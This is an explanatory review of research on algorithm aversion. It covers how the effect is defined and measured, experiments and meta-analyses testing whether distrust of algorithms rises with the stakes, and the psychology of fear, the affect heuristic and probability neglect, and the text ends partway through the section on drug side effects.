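# Why higher stakes make people distrust algorithms, and whether that distrust protects safety

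## What algorithm aversion is and how it is measured

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to choose or prefer a human over an algorithm, even when one knows the algorithm performs at least as well. Psychologists and economists have studied it in forecasting, medicine, finance, management and law. The term "algorithm" here covers statistical formulas and fixed decision rules as well as modern machine-learning systems, and much of the classic evidence concerns simple statistical models.

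In a typical case, people choose between a computer program that succeeds at a job 70 times in 100 and a human expert who succeeds 60 times in 100. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, gave this choice to 143 students at a German university. Each student played a businessperson choosing whether the program or the expert would carry out a customer service, and earned €4 if the service succeeded. A card draw settled the outcome, with seven winning cards in ten for the program and six in ten for the expert, so students didn't have to take the percentages on trust. Choosing the program would earn a student €2.80 on average and choosing the expert €2.40, yet 56 students (39%) chose the expert. Confusion is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers had excluded anyone who twice failed a test of the rules,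 but students who chose the expert gave up only 40 cents on average.

### Two definitions, two counts

Filiz and colleagues collected 24 differing definitions of algorithm aversion from earlier papers. Under the strict definition, people show aversion only when they reject an algorithm they know is better. Filiz and colleagues argue for this definition because people knowingly lower their expected gain only in that case. Under the broad definition, people show aversion whenever they discount advice because it came from a machine, even if the machine performs poorly. Other definitions fall in between, such as the one in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), which requires that the algorithm demonstrably outperform people but allows the resistance to be unconscious.

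Whether algorithm aversion is a mistake depends on how it is defined. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, distinguish three situations. Avoiding an algorithm looks like a serious error if it generally does better than people, may or may not be an error if nobody knows which does better, and appears to be right if people do better. Only the strict definition makes aversion an error in every case, so "distrust" is a safer word for the wider attitude.

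It also decides how much aversion there is to find. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, with 440 measured effects from 76,142 participants. It puts the average response to AI, compared with the response to a human, at d = −0.21. The statistic d (Cohen's d) is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread between individuals. By convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 large, and the minus sign here means that people favoured the human. The accompanying data tables, *Descriptive Statistics*, break the effects down by how the AI performed relative to the human:

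| AI's performance relative to the human | Effects | Average d |
|---|---|---|
| Superior | 35 | −0.11 (p = 0.27) |
| Equivalent | 102 | −0.23 (p < 0.001) |
| Inferior | 28 | −0.53 (p < 0.001) |
| No performance code | 275 | no estimate |

Under the broad definition, all 440 effects count, and they show a small but clear aversion. If the algorithm must be superior, only 35 effects (8%) count. Their average could easily be due to chance, though with so few effects a modest aversion cannot be ruled out. The 102 effects for an equally good AI do show aversion, but preferring an equally good human does not reduce accuracy. The 28 effects for an inferior AI show a preference for humans that most people would call sensible. Results also vary widely between studies, and the tables' estimated range for a new study runs from d = −1.20 (strong aversion) to d = 0.78 (strong liking).

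### Seeing the algorithm err

The idea of algorithm aversion is older than the term. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies forecasting outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, and concluded that statistical methods predicted better than human judges. A 2000 meta-analysis of 136 studies found that algorithms were 10% more accurate on average. Clinicians and other experts disliked Meehl's conclusion, but for decades the evidence for this was mostly anecdotal.

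In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named the phenomenon and identified a cause through five experiments. In three of them, participants played admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done. In the other two, they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Some participants first saw the model's forecasts and the true answers, some made their own forecasts and saw the results, some did both and some did neither. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or a human's (usually their own) would determine a cash bonus.

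The model always outperformed people, who made 15–29% more error on the students and 90–97% more on the airline passengers. Yet participants who had watched the model work were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Of the 741 people who saw both the model and the human perform, 610 saw the model do better. They too were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference was not statistically significant in one of the four studies that allowed the comparison (p = 0.11). The confidence ratings suggest that people judged the model's errors more harshly than their own. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen neither forecaster and 2.49 among those who had watched the model err. People's confidence in their own forecasts hardly changed after they made larger errors than the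 model.

Disappointment may explain part of this. In the larger of the two airline studies, participants with no experience of the task expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it ranked 6 exactly right. But Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern even among people who still thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. Of these people, 63% chose the model if they had not seen it perform, compared with 55% if they had.

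Participants who had seen no errors were more confident in the model than in the human, so these studies do not show a general dislike of algorithms. Later authors still often cited the paper as proof of a general aversion.

### Algorithm appreciation

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, looked at people who had no performance record to go on, and found the opposite preference. Algorithm appreciation means giving more weight to advice because it comes from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person. Their method isolates the label. Participants make an estimate, receive a piece of advice, and estimate again. Everybody gets the same number, but half read that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. (Both descriptions were true, since the advice was an average of earlier participants' guesses.) The researchers then compute the weight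 on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone looks at a photograph and guesses that the man in it weighs 143 pounds. The advice is 163 pounds, and the person settles on 152. The weight on advice is (152 − 143) / (163 − 143) = 9/20, or 0.45. If the person had moved only to 149, the weight would be 6/20, or 0.30. A score of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it.

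Those two scores match the averages that Logg and colleagues found with 202 participants and the same kind of photograph: 0.45 for advice from "an algorithm" and 0.30 for advice from people. Scores were also higher for the algorithm in forecasts of song rankings (0.37 against 0.21) and in guesses about whether one stranger would find another attractive (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers, recruited largely through a mailing list for the study of judgment, to predict the attraction result. On average, the researchers predicted aversion.

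In another experiment, Logg and colleagues used the airline task from Dietvorst and colleagues but gave participants no feedback on performance. When the alternative was another participant, 88% staked their bonus on the model, compared with 66% when the alternative was themselves. So some apparent aversion to algorithms is probably attachment to one's own opinion. A sample of 70 US national security professionals, whose jobs involve forecasting, heavily discounted advice from any source and were less accurate than lay people who had received the algorithm's advice.

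Logg and colleagues see no conflict with the 2015 results, which is fair, since people will often start with an algorithm and then drop it once they watch it fail. But "appreciation" is not quite the right word for what they found in a follow-up with 671 participants, who gave an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's, but still far too little. The study compared advice from one randomly chosen person with advice from an algorithm that combined 314 people's guesses. Logg and colleagues calculate that participants would have been most accurate if they had given the person a weight of 0.5 and the algorithm a weight of 1. The actual weights were 0.24 and 0.34.

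A second meta-analysis, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), covers 442 effects from 163 studies. It found that people tend to prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment (d = 0.27), and tend to prefer humans when either condition fails (d = −0.50). MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives sales forecasting and the dating of paintings as examples of the first kind of task, and skin cancer diagnosis as one where people are reluctant to use an AI even if it is as good as a doctor. Skin cancer diagnosis also has higher stakes than most sales forecasts, which shows that a need for personal treatment and high stakes can easily occur together.

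### Ratings, choices and weights

The studies above rely on different measurements, and much of the disagreement comes from treating them as one.

Attitude ratings are the easiest measure to collect. The researcher asks how much participants trust a human and an algorithm for some task and subtracts one score from the other. These ratings respond to small changes of label. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) gave AI language models a trust questionnaire from earlier human research. The models also rated the human above the algorithm, and the gap changed when "algorithm" became "expert algorithm". In a one-off choice, such as the one between the 70% program and the 60% expert, people must commit to one option, often with money at risk. But a choice doesn't show how strong the preference is, since a person who barely prefers the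 expert counts the same as one who would never use a machine. Weight on advice is graded, and it records a change in what the person actually does. It has no value when someone's first guess already equals the advice, and it is of little use in cases where the machine acts alone and nobody revises an estimate.

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is acting on an algorithm's output, and one is a poor predictor of the other. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice...*, asked people to forecast geopolitical events. Participants said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, but these preferences did not affect how much they changed their forecasts after receiving advice. That depended mainly on how far the advice was from their initial forecast and how confident the adviser was. In Dietvorst and colleagues'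 research, most participants who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human. Harvey and De Baets, in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, suspect that findings about feedback contradict each other because some experiments asked for a choice and others measured advice-taking.

Most of the evidence comes from measures of attitudes. Of the 440 effects in *Not all AI is created equal*, only 67 come from behavioural measures and only 52 from studies with real incentives. Aversion was somewhat weaker in the behavioural effects than in the others (−0.14 against −0.23), though that difference could be chance. In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, appreciation was weaker in behaviour than in attitudes. Perhaps people express stronger views of machines, favourable or unfavourable, than they act on. Some people also follow AI advice when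 it is wrong, which a questionnaire about trust may not detect at all.

### What "stakes" can mean

*Who's Sense is This?* (2026) suggests that the 2015 and 2019 studies disagree because people avoid algorithms when a bad decision could do harm, as in university admissions, but not when little is at stake, as in song rankings. The paper infers this from comparing the studies, but their results fit it poorly. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people also avoided the model when predicting airline passenger counts, where nothing depended on the answer, and Logg and colleagues found that a large majority chose the model for the same task. Whether people had seen the model make mistakes explains the difference better. Testing the effect of stakes requires an experiment that varies them and holds everything else constant.

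Stakes are the size of the consequences of a wrong decision. They depend on severity, or how badly an error hurts each person affected, and on how many people it affects. They also depend on irreversibility, since a wrong bill can be refunded but a death is permanent. Finally, they include what the decision-maker may lose, such as money, a job or a reputation, while the harm falls on someone else.

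Experiments usually vary only one aspect of the stakes. Filiz and colleagues gave students different scenarios, from weather forecasts to the reading of medical scans, to vary how badly a failure would hurt the customer. The student's own €4 stayed the same, and no real patients were involved. Irreversibility also varied but was not measured, since some scenarios involved a possible death and others a dull date. The 440 effects were coded only as having "high" or "low" consequences. In a catastrophic-risk domain, where one failure could kill very many people or do irreversible harm, such as nuclear command or dangerous biology, the severity of harm, the number of people affected and irreversibility all reach their extremes together, and a laboratory experiment can only describe such a case to participants.

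The two most important questions about using algorithms in grave decisions are whether distrust rises with the stakes and whether that distrust makes anyone safer. Distrust could rise steeply without protecting anyone. When the program succeeds 70% of the time and the expert 60%, each person who switches to the expert adds ten failures per hundred jobs, so if fear of a grave outcome drives people to the expert, it also makes that outcome more frequent. Outside the laboratory, however, people aren't given the true success rates with proof. A new system may have a short record, or one compiled by the company that sells it, and the same reluctance could then keep a dangerous system out of use.

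## Does distrust rise with the stakes?

Algorithm aversion rises with the stakes only if the gap in trust between humans and algorithms widens as the consequences grow. Finding that people trust algorithms less with grave tasks isn't enough to show this. People judge a fatal mistake more harshly than a harmless one, whoever makes it, so they may trust humans less with those tasks too. Two experiments from one German laboratory found that the gap widened with the stakes, while three studies elsewhere found that it stayed the same or narrowed. A meta-analysis of earlier studies found a small difference in the expected direction that could be due to chance.

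### Six services with the same odds

Filiz and colleagues tested whether distrust rises with the stakes by asking 143 students to choose between a program that succeeds 70% of the time and an expert who succeeds 60% of the time. Each student saw one of six services. Three were driving passengers, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal case files, where a failure could lead to someone losing their life or freedom. The other three were matching people for dates, choosing recipes for meal boxes and forecasting the weather. The odds and the pay were the same for all six. The researchers expected students to think harder about a serious decision, as people do when choosing a heart surgeon, and so to pick the better program more often.

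Instead, students chose the expert more often in the three grave services (35 of 71, or 49.3%) than in the three trivial ones (21 of 72, or 29.2%). If gravity made no difference, a gap at least this wide would occur about 14 times in 1,000 (p = 0.014). With so few students, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 36 percentage points.

Before choosing, each student rated how serious a failure would be, from 0 to 10. The ratings and choices for each service were:

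| Service | Average gravity rating | Chose the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Reading MRI scans | 9.42 | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Driving passengers | 8.88 | 12 of 25 (48%) |
| Assessing criminal files | 8.68 | 12 of 22 (55%) |
| Choosing recipes | 7.87 | 9 of 23 (39%) |
| Matching people for dates | 6.33 | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| Forecasting the weather | 5.52 | 6 of 25 (24%) |

Across all 143 students, each extra point in rated gravity lowered the chance of choosing the program by 3.9 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0.5 to 7.3. Everyone who rated the gravity at 0 or 1 chose the program, as did slightly more than half of those who rated it at 9 or 10.

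The students also rated the "trivial" services as fairly serious, at 6.5 on average. They rated recipes almost as serious as criminal files, perhaps because they were thinking of allergies or food poisoning. Among the three grave services, the expert was least popular for the one rated most serious, but the expert's popularity differed by only a student or two.

A bigger problem is that the six services differ in much more than how serious a mistake would be. Reading a scan is harder than choosing a recipe, and few students have done it. Judging a criminal file raises moral questions that a weather forecast does not. Weather services have used computer models for decades, while driverless cars are newer and their crashes make the news. A student who chose the human driver may have been thinking about the state of the technology rather than how bad a crash would be.

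Filiz and colleagues tried to deal with this by regrouping the services. Six services can form two groups of three in ten ways, and they tested all ten. Only the split by gravity passed the usual threshold of p = 0.05. Students were not significantly more likely to reject the program for unfamiliar activities than for everyday ones (p = 0.586), or for tasks that need human skills such as empathy (p = 0.994). The next strongest result was for the maturity of the technology. Students chose the program 68% of the time where automation is already common and 53% where it isn't (p = 0.056).

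The researchers conclude that gravity matters most. Gravity does rank first in their test, but six services are too few to separate its effect from that of everything that goes with it. They also argue that the 3.9-point estimate avoids this problem because it uses each student's own rating regardless of the service, but the service largely determines the rating. A student who worries about errors in general might also give high ratings and prefer humans. And rating the gravity of a failure just before choosing may make people think about it more than they otherwise would.

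This weakness is worse in surveys. Filiz and colleagues cite one by Grzymek and Puntschuh in which people were less willing to use an algorithm to diagnose disease or judge creditworthiness than to check spelling or find the best travel route. These tasks differ in much more than their stakes.

### One company, two descriptions

In *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026) described the mixture of scenarios as the major weakness of their laboratory's 2023 experiment and used a single scenario instead. Each of 150 students imagined helping to manage a large company that faced a complicated decision and lacked the expertise to make it. They could follow an experienced management consultant, who gets such decisions right 60% of the time, or a specialised computer program, which gets them right 70% of the time.

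Only the description of the consequences differed. Half the students read that the decision was not very important and that success or failure would barely change turnover and profit. The other half read that success would improve both significantly, while failure would cut them dramatically and could end the company. The second version raised both the possible gain and the possible loss, so the experiment can't show which of the two influenced the students.

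In the low-stakes version, 13 of 75 students (17.3%) chose the consultant, compared with 23 of 75 (30.7%) in the high-stakes version. The difference of 13 percentage points narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The researchers had predicted a rise, and a one-sided test would give p = 0.028. Either way, the estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from about zero to 27 points. An experiment would need about 315 students, roughly twice as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 13 points.

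Filiz and colleagues report a stronger result for the 99 business students, who may find such a scenario more familiar. Among them, 11.5% chose the consultant at low stakes and 36.2% at high stakes (p = 0.008). Subtracting them from the totals leaves 51 students from other faculties, who chose the consultant less often at high stakes (6 of 28, or 21%) than at low stakes (7 of 23, or 30%). These numbers are far too small to show that high stakes made the other students trust the program more. But the stronger result depends on a subgroup that the researchers' hypothesis didn't mention.

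In both versions, students earned €1 for a success and nothing for a failure, so choosing the consultant cost them ten cents on average whether the imaginary company faced a small dip in profit or bankruptcy. A student who cared only about the money, or only about the company, had the same reason to choose the program in both versions. Filiz and colleagues kept the payment equal because each student saw just one version and would not have noticed a difference in pay. That reasoning holds for small differences, but someone with a month's rent at risk might well think harder than someone with €1 at risk. The experiment shows that describing grave consequences can lead some people to reject the better option when doing so costs them almost nothing.

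### Studies that found no rise

Saragih and Morrison found the reverse of the German result. They gave 218 people hypothetical decisions about taxi routes, films, restaurants, medical treatment, savings and evacuation from a bush fire. They also varied the algorithm's record, which was equal to the human expert's, above average or far better. Participants rated how significant each decision was and how likely they would be to take the algorithm's advice over the expert's. They were more willing to take it when its record was better and when the decision was more significant. The effect of significance appeared mainly when the algorithm's record was far better than the expert's.

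This study shares the main weakness of the 2023 experiment, because a bush fire differs from a film in more than its seriousness. The researchers also sorted the decisions into low and high stakes using the participants' own ratings. Nobody earned or lost anything, and stating a likelihood is easier than making a decision. So the study can't overturn the German results, but it suggests a way to reconcile the findings. When a program succeeds 70% of the time and an expert 60%, people may see little reason to give up the expert for only ten points. If the lead is very large, high stakes may make people pay more attention to it. An experiment could test this by varying both the lead and the consequences within one scenario, which neither German experiment did.

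Research on how people react to mistakes has produced a null result on this question. In *To err is human, not algorithmic*, Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021) told online participants about John, whose job or mortgage application had failed because of a mistake. Versions of the story varied in whether a human or an algorithm had made the mistake and whether the consequences for John were mild or severe. The researchers recruited 880 people and kept the 709 who passed checks on whether they had read the story properly.

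People reacted worse to the algorithm on several measures. On five-point scales, they found its mistake less acceptable (2.59 against 2.81) and were keener to stop using it than to fire the human (3.38 against 2.44). Severity affected how upset people were (p = 0.001) and how acceptable they found the mistake (p = 0.043), but it did not significantly change the gap between human and algorithm on either measure (p = 0.64 and p = 0.53). The same was true for eight of the nine reactions measured. In the exception, participants were slightly less keen on further training for the recruiter or loan officer when the consequences were severe, while their wish to improve the algorithm stayed the same.

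This is the largest of the direct tests and it holds the type of task constant, so it is evidence against the idea that severity makes people harsher towards machines in particular. It is weaker evidence about whom people choose in the first place. Renier and colleagues' participants knew that the mistake had happened and were judging who was at fault, whereas someone choosing between a program and a doctor is trying to avoid a mistake. Losing a mortgage is also much less serious than having a tumour missed.

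A 2023 master's dissertation tested whether the stakes affect how people take advice, using imaginary investments. Its 384 British participants said what share of some savings they would invest, received advice from either a human adviser or an AI, and then answered again. They gave the human's advice more weight (0.61 against 0.45, where 1 means adopting the advice). The gap was 0.14 for the low-risk investment and 0.18 for the high-risk one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants also put 42% of the savings into the low-risk investment and only 25% into the high-risk one, so the low-stakes group had more money at stake, which may have shrunk the difference in stakes. The study deserves less weight than the others because it was a student project and involved no real money. It mainly shows that the rise in distrust is not large enough to appear in every experiment.

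### What the pooled studies show

Pooling studies covers more people and more tasks, but gives far less control over what differs between them. *Not all AI is created equal* classified 162 of its 440 effects as concerning high-consequence tasks and the other 278 as concerning low-consequence ones. Responses to AI averaged d = −0.28 for high-consequence tasks and −0.17 for low-consequence ones, where a negative value means people favoured the human.

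These effects are small. If people rate their trust on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, d = −0.17 means that the AI's average rating is about a quarter of a point lower than the human's, and d = −0.28 means it is about four-tenths of a point lower. The gap is about a sixth of a point larger when consequences are high. The average response to AI is lower than about 57% of responses to a human in the low-consequence group, and about 61% in the high-consequence group.

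Aversion is 0.11 greater at high stakes than at low stakes (p = 0.11), with a plausible range from 0.03 smaller to 0.25 greater. The pooled data are therefore compatible with no effect of stakes and with a moderate one. The analysis also uses only two levels of stakes, grouping everything from loan applications to medical emergencies together, so it would miss a steep rise in aversion at the highest stakes.

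Aversion to algorithms does not closely track the severity of possible harm across fields. It was strongest in transport (d = −0.80), though that figure rests on only seven effects and is very uncertain. Legal matters and public safety came next (−0.45), followed by social welfare (−0.40) and investing and finance (−0.26). Healthcare, where mistakes can kill, averaged −0.19, almost the same as entertainment and lifestyle (−0.18). Aversion was weakest in operations and management (−0.12). If severity were the main cause, healthcare should be near the top. Decisions about crime and welfare benefits raise questions of fairness to individuals, which may bother people more than the size of the harm.

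Aversion is also stronger in what people feel than in what they think. Measures of feeling averaged −0.31, and measures of judgment, such as how competent the AI seems, averaged −0.11, a difference that is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002). Behavioural responses fell in between at −0.22. (This is a looser category than the 67 effects that came from measures of actual behaviour.)

Aversion has also weakened over time, from an average of −0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019 to −0.12 in studies from 2020 onwards. In the recent group, judgments of AI no longer differed from judgments of humans (d = 0.02), but feelings (−0.17) and behavioural responses (−0.19) still favoured the human. The newest studies date from 2023, so the averages don't cover people's experience of later, much more capable systems. The published results don't separate high-stakes from low-stakes studies within each period,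 so it is unclear whether the penalty for high stakes has also shrunk.

A newer meta-analysis suggests that risk does not have a general effect. Miederer, Gelbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, analysed 1,191 effects from 162 articles on customer service by automated agents such as robots and chatbots. They sorted tasks by the kind of risk. A task had functional risk if the agent might do the job worse than the customer expected, as with financial advice. It had psychological risk if it might hurt the customer's self-esteem, as with private tutoring, and social risk if the customer might lose face in front of bystanders.

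People generally saw automated agents as less competent than humans. This gap was smaller in tasks with functional risk (a standardised effect of −0.057) than in tasks without it (−0.167), and it disappeared in tasks with psychological risk. Only social risk widened it, from −0.141 to −0.418. These effects are on a correlation scale, and doubling them gives a rough equivalent in d. Miederer and colleagues suggest that customers value a machine's consistency when a poor result is possible, and its lack of opinions when they might feel judged.

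These results don't directly contradict the German experiments, because functional risk is the risk that the agent underperforms, regardless of how much harm would follow. They also concern people's impressions of service agents rather than choices between them. But they make it hard to claim that people turn to humans whenever something could go wrong.

### What "stakes" may stand in for

High-stakes tasks usually differ from low-stakes ones in other ways too. A cancer diagnosis, for example, is difficult, concerns a particular patient, and would otherwise be made by a highly trained doctor. Any of these differences could make people prefer a human, even if they gave no thought to how bad a mistake would be.

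Two such features are perceived capability and the need for personal treatment, which *AI aversion or appreciation?* uses to explain preferences. That meta-analysis covers 93 kinds of decision, including cancer diagnosis, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI*. The meta-analysis's supplement gives averages, with eight extreme results removed, for the three combinations in which people preferred the human: d = −0.43 when the AI seemed capable but the task was personal, −0.36 when the AI seemed less capable and the task was personal, and −0.47 when the AI seemed less capable and the task was impersonal. Either a seemingly less capable AI or a personal task was enough to produce aversion, and combining them didn't make it stronger.

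Medicine and law often raise one or both of these doubts, so a person who seems to be reacting to the stakes may be reacting to the doubts instead. The meta-analysis can't settle this because it didn't test stakes. It did test a related factor, using 13 people's ratings of how much each kind of decision involves emotions. Where the AI seemed capable, the average was d = 0.18 for emotional decisions and 0.07 for unemotional ones. Where it seemed less capable, the averages were −0.50 and −0.53. Whether a decision was emotional made little difference once perceived capability was taken into account. Emotional decisions are not always grave, though. Choosing a partner, for example, involves plenty of feeling but little danger.

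The effects behind *Not all AI is created equal* also vary more with other features of a study than with the consequences of the task:

| Comparison | Average d | p for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| High consequences / low consequences | −0.28 / −0.17 | 0.11 |
| AI with extensive autonomy / limited autonomy | −0.28 / −0.05 | < 0.001 |
| Human expert as the alternative / non-expert | −0.27 / 0.01 | 0.012 |

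People showed almost no aversion to an AI with limited autonomy, or to one that competed with an ordinary person. Grave decisions tend to go to experts, so studies of them will often compare the AI with a doctor or judge. Some of the small increase in aversion when consequences are high may therefore come from the comparison with an expert.

The German experiments partly test these explanations. In both, the human was always a trained professional, so the choice of comparison can't explain the gap. Personal treatment doesn't explain the 2023 results well either, because matching people for dates is a very personal service, yet three-quarters of the students who read about it chose the program.

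Perceived capability is harder to rule out as an explanation. The instructions fixed the success rates, and students saw the cards that would settle the outcome, but they may still have brought their own beliefs about driverless cars or weather models. The counts from Filiz and colleagues allow a rough separation of perceived capability from gravity. Among the three services with mature technology, 46% of students chose the expert for the grave one (MRI scans), compared with 24% for the two trivial ones (dating and weather). Among the three with less mature technology, 51% chose the expert for the two grave ones (driving and criminal files), compared with 39% for the trivial one (recipes). Students rejected the algorithm more often for grave tasks in both halves, which is some evidence that gravity matters separately. But each half contains only about 70 students, and the gaps of 21 and 12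 points could easily change in a larger sample.

The 2026 experiment offers better evidence because its two versions used the same task, expert and success rates. If its 13-point gap is real, the described consequences caused it. But the higher stakes may have had this effect by making students doubt the program's capability. A student might accept that the program gets 70 in 100 decisions right and still wonder whether that record applies to the one decision that could bankrupt the company. Filiz and colleagues did not ask students whether they believed the success rates, and adding that question would be an easy improvement.

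### How large and how firm

Distrust of algorithms probably does rise with the stakes, but the rise is modest and the evidence for it is weak. The only experiment that found a rise while changing nothing but the consequences estimated it at 13 percentage points, with a range of plausible values that just reaches zero. The 2023 experiment found a larger gap of 20 points, but the situations it compared differed in more than gravity. Both results come from students at one university who gave up a few cents, and no independent team covered here has reproduced them.

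The German experiments also found a larger effect than the pooled studies. By a standard conversion, their gaps equal d values of roughly 0.4 and 0.5, about four times the pooled difference of 0.11. Small experiments tend to exaggerate effects because a small sample reaches significance only when the gap is large. The pooled figure may be too low because its high-consequence group contains many tasks that are only moderately serious. It is reasonable to guess that the true effect lies between the two, but it could still be zero.

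Even at the upper end of the estimates, high stakes would change the choice of only one or two people in ten. Half of the students in the grave 2023 scenarios still chose the program, as did 69% of those who read that the company might collapse. The worst outcomes in these studies are a death, a ruined firm or a bush fire, all imaginary. None of the studies can show whether distrust keeps rising, levels off or reverses when a failure could kill thousands.

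## Feelings about severe outcomes

In both German experiments, more students chose the human expert when the consequences were grave. Someone who chose purely by calculation would become less likely to pick the expert as the stakes rose, because the expected harm from the expert's extra failures grows with the harm each failure does. Suppose a program fails 30% of the time and an expert 40%. Choosing the expert then adds an expected loss of €5 per job if a failure costs €50, and €5,000 if it costs €50,000.

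Higher stakes could make people distrust algorithms because people imagine a failure, become afraid, and react to that fear instead of calculating the risk. Researchers have tested these steps mostly with insurance, drug side effects and nuclear power, so applying them to algorithms takes some inference.

### From image to feeling

In *Risk as Feelings* (2001), Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues distinguished anticipated emotions from anticipatory ones. An anticipated emotion is one a person expects to feel later, such as regret, and it can enter a calculation like any other consequence. An anticipatory emotion is the fear or dread a person feels while deciding. Under their "risk-as-feelings" hypothesis, people assess a risk by calculation but also react to it emotionally, and when the two conflict, the emotion often determines what they do.

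Fear and calculation can disagree because a calculation depends on how likely and how bad an outcome is, whereas fear depends heavily on how vividly a person can picture it. In one experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people would pay more for flight insurance against death from "terrorist acts" than for insurance against death from any cause, although the broader policy covers terrorism too. Probability has much less effect on fear. In laboratory studies, people waited through a countdown to a possible electric shock while researchers recorded their heart rate and skin conductance. Expecting a stronger shock produced more arousal, but the chance of getting the shock made no difference unless it was zero.

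Evidence that fear then drives the choice is less direct. Loewenstein and colleagues asked 115 students to imagine discovering that their taxi driver was drunk. Students thought they would be more worried than the average student, and more likely to get out and walk. Those who saw a larger gap in worry also tended to see a larger gap in behaviour (a correlation of 0.58). But the students only imagined the situation, and a correlation between two self-ratings can't show that worry caused the decision.

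Fear can also help people make better choices. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, which helps link thoughts with emotions, played a card game in which two decks paid well but occasionally produced ruinous losses. Healthy players became physically tense before drawing from those decks and learned to avoid them. The patients showed no such tension and often went bankrupt, even though they understood the game. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that if the frightening decks had paid better on average, the patients would have done better than the healthy players. If people find a program that succeeds 70% of the time frightening, it resembles a frightening deck that pays better on average.

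### Why judged risk and benefit move in opposite directions

Feelings can also attach to a technology as a whole. Dangerous activities usually have large benefits, because societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless. In surveys, however, people who rate a technology as riskier tend to rate it as less beneficial. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people base both ratings on affect, their quick overall sense of whether the technology is good or bad. Using this feeling as a shortcut is called the affect heuristic. Someone who dislikes nuclear power, for example, will judge it dangerous and not very useful without considering the two questions separately.

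In the first of two tests of the idea, Finucane and colleagues asked 54 Australian students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 activities and technologies. About half had only 5.2 seconds per rating, which should make them rely more on feeling because they had less time to analyse. For a typical item, the correlation between risk and benefit ratings was −0.12 without a time limit and −0.37 with one. When the researchers calculated a correlation for each student, the difference was smaller (−0.33 against −0.45) and fell just short of statistical significance, even on a one-sided test.

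In the second experiment, 219 American students read a short text about either the risks or the benefits of a technology. Students who read that nuclear power has a good safety record lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text did not mention benefits. Many students didn't follow this pattern. The texts shifted the intended rating in only half of cases. In those cases, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time and in the opposite direction 23% of the time.

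*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) mostly confirmed the result in a much larger replication of the second experiment, with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Texts about high risk lowered the benefit ratings by 1.01 points, and texts about low risk raised them by 0.74. Texts about high benefits lowered the risk ratings by 0.62. But texts about low benefits did not raise the risk ratings, which fell slightly, by 0.14. Efendic and colleagues also note that neither they nor Finucane's team showed that feeling produces the link between risk and benefit ratings. Without feeling anything, a reader might reason that a technology with a good safety record must be well run, and so is probably useful.

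If the affect heuristic influences choices about algorithms, people who feel uneasy about an algorithm might discount its benefits, including a better success rate. A student uneasy about a driverless car, for example, might doubt that it succeeds 70% of the time, even after reading that it does. An experimenter could test this by asking students to estimate the program's success rate after they read about the consequences.

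### Probability neglect

Fear of an outcome could also make its odds matter less, even to people who believe them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls it probability neglect when people react to how bad an outcome would be with little regard to how likely it is. The best-known evidence comes from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001). When the prize was certain, most people preferred cash to a kiss from their favourite film star, but when the chance of winning was very small, most preferred the kiss. The low odds reduced the appeal of the cash more than that of the kiss.

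They found the same effect with unpleasant outcomes. Participants gave the most they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or receiving a brief, painful electric shock, at different probabilities. Loewenstein and colleagues report these prices:

| Outcome to avoid | Price at a 1% chance | Price at a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Painful electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The expected loss on the $20 is 20 cents at a 1% chance and $19.80 at 99%, so the prices people offered to avoid losing it roughly followed the odds. The price they offered to avoid the shock rose by less than half, from $7 to $10, while the shock became 99 times as likely. If a near-certain shock is worth $10 to avoid, a 1% chance of it should be worth about ten cents.

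*The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, 2014) later examined how people make such decisions. The researchers first asked Swiss students what they would pay to avoid each of 12 drug side effects. Suppose a student would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. The student would then choose between a drug with a 15% chance of fever and one with a 10% chance of insomnia, and separately between a 15% chance of losing 20 francs and a 10% chance of losing 25. The expected losses are 3 francs and 2.50 francs, so the 10% risk is better in both choices. But a student who uses minimax, a strategy that ignores the odds and compares only the worst outcomes, will choose the drug that may cause fever.

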